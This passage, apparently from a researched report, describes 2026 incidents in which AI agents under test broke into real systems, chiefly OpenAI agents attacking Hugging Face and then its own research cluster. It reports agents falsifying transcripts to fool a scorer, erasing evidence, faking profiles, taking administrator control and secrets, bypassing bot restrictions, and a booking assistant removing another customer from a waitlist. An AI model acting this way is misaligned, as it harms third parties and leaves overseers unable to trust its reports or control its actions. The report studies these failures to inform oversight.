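| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems almost eight days before the alert of July 19. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* had reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI did not notice for a week, which was about right. Hugging Face noticed sooner and said publicly that its own AI had been integral to detecting the breach, according to Scientific American.

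OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the incident with this behaviour in mind.

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days by the time of the alert, so OpenAI's response did not end it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI's shutdown ended a later stage, in which agents were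 working their way into OpenAI's own systems.

By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every task using that family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference on the main model. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic.

There is no sign that any of the agents carried on once OpenAI had stopped serving their models, which gives the dependence argument some support. But OpenAI first had to recognise the problem, and it knew more about these agents than it would about a customer's, because it had started them itself on its own computers. Even so, it needed ten days after the alert to find the last version of the model. Commercial services have safeguards that these tests lacked, so an agent renting its model might have been noticed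 earlier.

### Whether any agent ran a model elsewhere

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Wijk and colleagues describe any attempt by an agent to copy its model's weights or to run any model on a computer outside OpenAI. Of the three jobs an agent involves, the July agents moved only one outside the company. They ran commands on other people's machines, while the models that chose those commands stayed at OpenAI.

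A large project to run models elsewhere would probably have been noticed, because it would have produced many messages and the investigators' software sorted the board's traffic into 56 kinds of work. A brief attempt by one agent could have been missed. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans and deleting messages, but running a model elsewhere was not one of them. Their evidence stops on July 13, and the only detailed account of the next six days is OpenAI's.

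The absence of an attempt also does not show that the agents would have failed. They controlled a machine outside OpenAI, had places to store files, and had collected dozens of keys for other companies' services, though neither report says whether any of those keys would have worked with a model API. The agents had also broken into a company whose business includes hosting open-weight models. But a copy running elsewhere would not have helped any of them pass its test, so they had little reason to make one. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about what agents would do to keep running, though it shows a lot about how far they will go to complete a task.

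### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with them. The agreement excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

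Their conclusions changed as they received more transcripts. On the second visit they had about 285, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity by OpenAI's later estimate. On the third they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands or results that were not what they appeared to be. All the examples they found were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

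The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI provided the model use for free, worth about $400,000 or roughly $300 per transcript. The researchers took no other payment.

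OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. These are substantial limits on the only independent study of the incident, and outsiders know about them mainly because the investigators listed them.

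Fortune (2026) reported in late July that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI about the attack, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, the same day as the independent one.

### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own past test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the real systems of three organisations. If each incident involved a single run, the rate was:

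3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 47,000

A company that does 10,000 such runs would then have about a 19% chance of at least one break-in. People who check a sample of transcripts by hand can easily miss an event this rare, but a large developer should still expect it to happen.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it went unnoticed for at least eleven weeks. Sophos credits Anthropic with finding the incidents itself. Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, counts them as a failure of detection, because only a retrospective review found them. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic did look, but only after another company's incident gave it a reason to. Simonnet adds that Meta heard about one of its own incidents from a testing partner, and that two of the year's cases came from internet connections that people had left open. An agent that uses an open connection shows much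 less skill at breaking out than OpenAI's agents did, although it may harm the victim just as much.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents using Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the evidence, Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's Sol had also taken "unsanctioned" actions, according to Fortune. The institute described "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". SoftwareSeni, a software company, writes that the most serious attempts failed. In one of them, an agent submitted a malicious change to a software project and its maintainer rejected it. The institute reported the agents' activity to GitHub, which confirmed that the activity broke its terms.

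Two details of the institute's case bear on whether agents could run themselves. The fake profiles suggest that some agents can open accounts on real services, which the July agents apparently could not do at Hugging Face. Erasing evidence of an attack also makes agents harder for anyone to find, whereas the July agents mostly aimed to deceive an automated scorer and rarely considered human observers. Neither detail shows how long an agent's account would last or whether the agent could use it to pay for anything.

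### Agents that already had web access

Some agents exceeded their limits without escaping from anything. In early September, Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in the spring. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents used the site as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. The Nightingale collective, an independent group, had identified the agents' posts.

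Within days, researchers found traces of agents on at least twelve more websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that these agents seemed to be a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that they had permission to use the web. They made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also found exposed access keys and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was public, and the researchers said the agents had only got around a restriction on bots.

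These incidents show that agents on unrelated tasks will use ordinary websites as shared memory if they come across each other's notes, though "hacked" is too strong a word for most of what they did. The notes remain after the agents stop, and no model provider can delete them. The chemistry edits ran from May to July and became public in September because outsiders went looking. OpenAI said on September 5 that in the following weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

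In the mildest case, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that was full. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer from the list. The day after the news broke, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, published a note pointing out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it (ASD, 2026).

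The assistant wasn't trying to outlast or evade anyone, but its case is still useful because it was an ordinary agent doing a routine task. It hadn't been given an impossible test, and no researchers had weakened its safeguards. The agent described earlier that tried to mine cryptocurrency came closer to what a self-running agent would have to do, because it could have used the cryptocurrency to pay for itself.

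### How near any of them came to escaping

Sourbut's types fit the incidents roughly as follows.

| Incident | Who started the agents | Who noticed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Breaking out, then breaking in |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, months later | Breaking in |
| Meta's incident | Unclear | A testing partner | Breaking in |
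| AI Security Institute's tests | The institute | The institute | Breaking in, with the most serious attempts unsuccessful |
| Wikis and text-sharing sites | OpenAI, apparently | Outside researchers | At most a mild form of breaking in |
| Gym booking | A private user | Probably the user | Breaking in |

None of the published accounts describes an agent that kept running after the people responsible for it tried to stop it, or a model that ran on a machine an agent had obtained for itself. No account of a full escape appears to have come out between Sourbut's article and early December 2026. Little is public about what ended most of the smaller incidents. The agents may have finished their tasks or used up their budgets, in which case the incidents don't show whether anyone could have stopped them.

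Insider infiltration is harder to rule out. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a cluster of linked research computers that ran the company's test environments. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security tools. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Some of the agents used a different research model from the one used in the Hugging Face attack, and they got in with material that earlier agents had left behind.

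Whether this counts as infiltration depends on how much the agents' purpose matters. They had control that no one had given them, inside the company that made them, but they seem to have wanted it for the test. One solved its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began shutting the runs down. OpenAI's report does not describe any agent setting up a second, unmonitored harness that called the company's own models, which is the kind of lost agent Redwood Research worries about. Because these agents had administrator control of a research cluster, they would have been better placed to try this than the agents in any other incident. OpenAI removed the footholds it knew about and began rebuilding the whole cluster.
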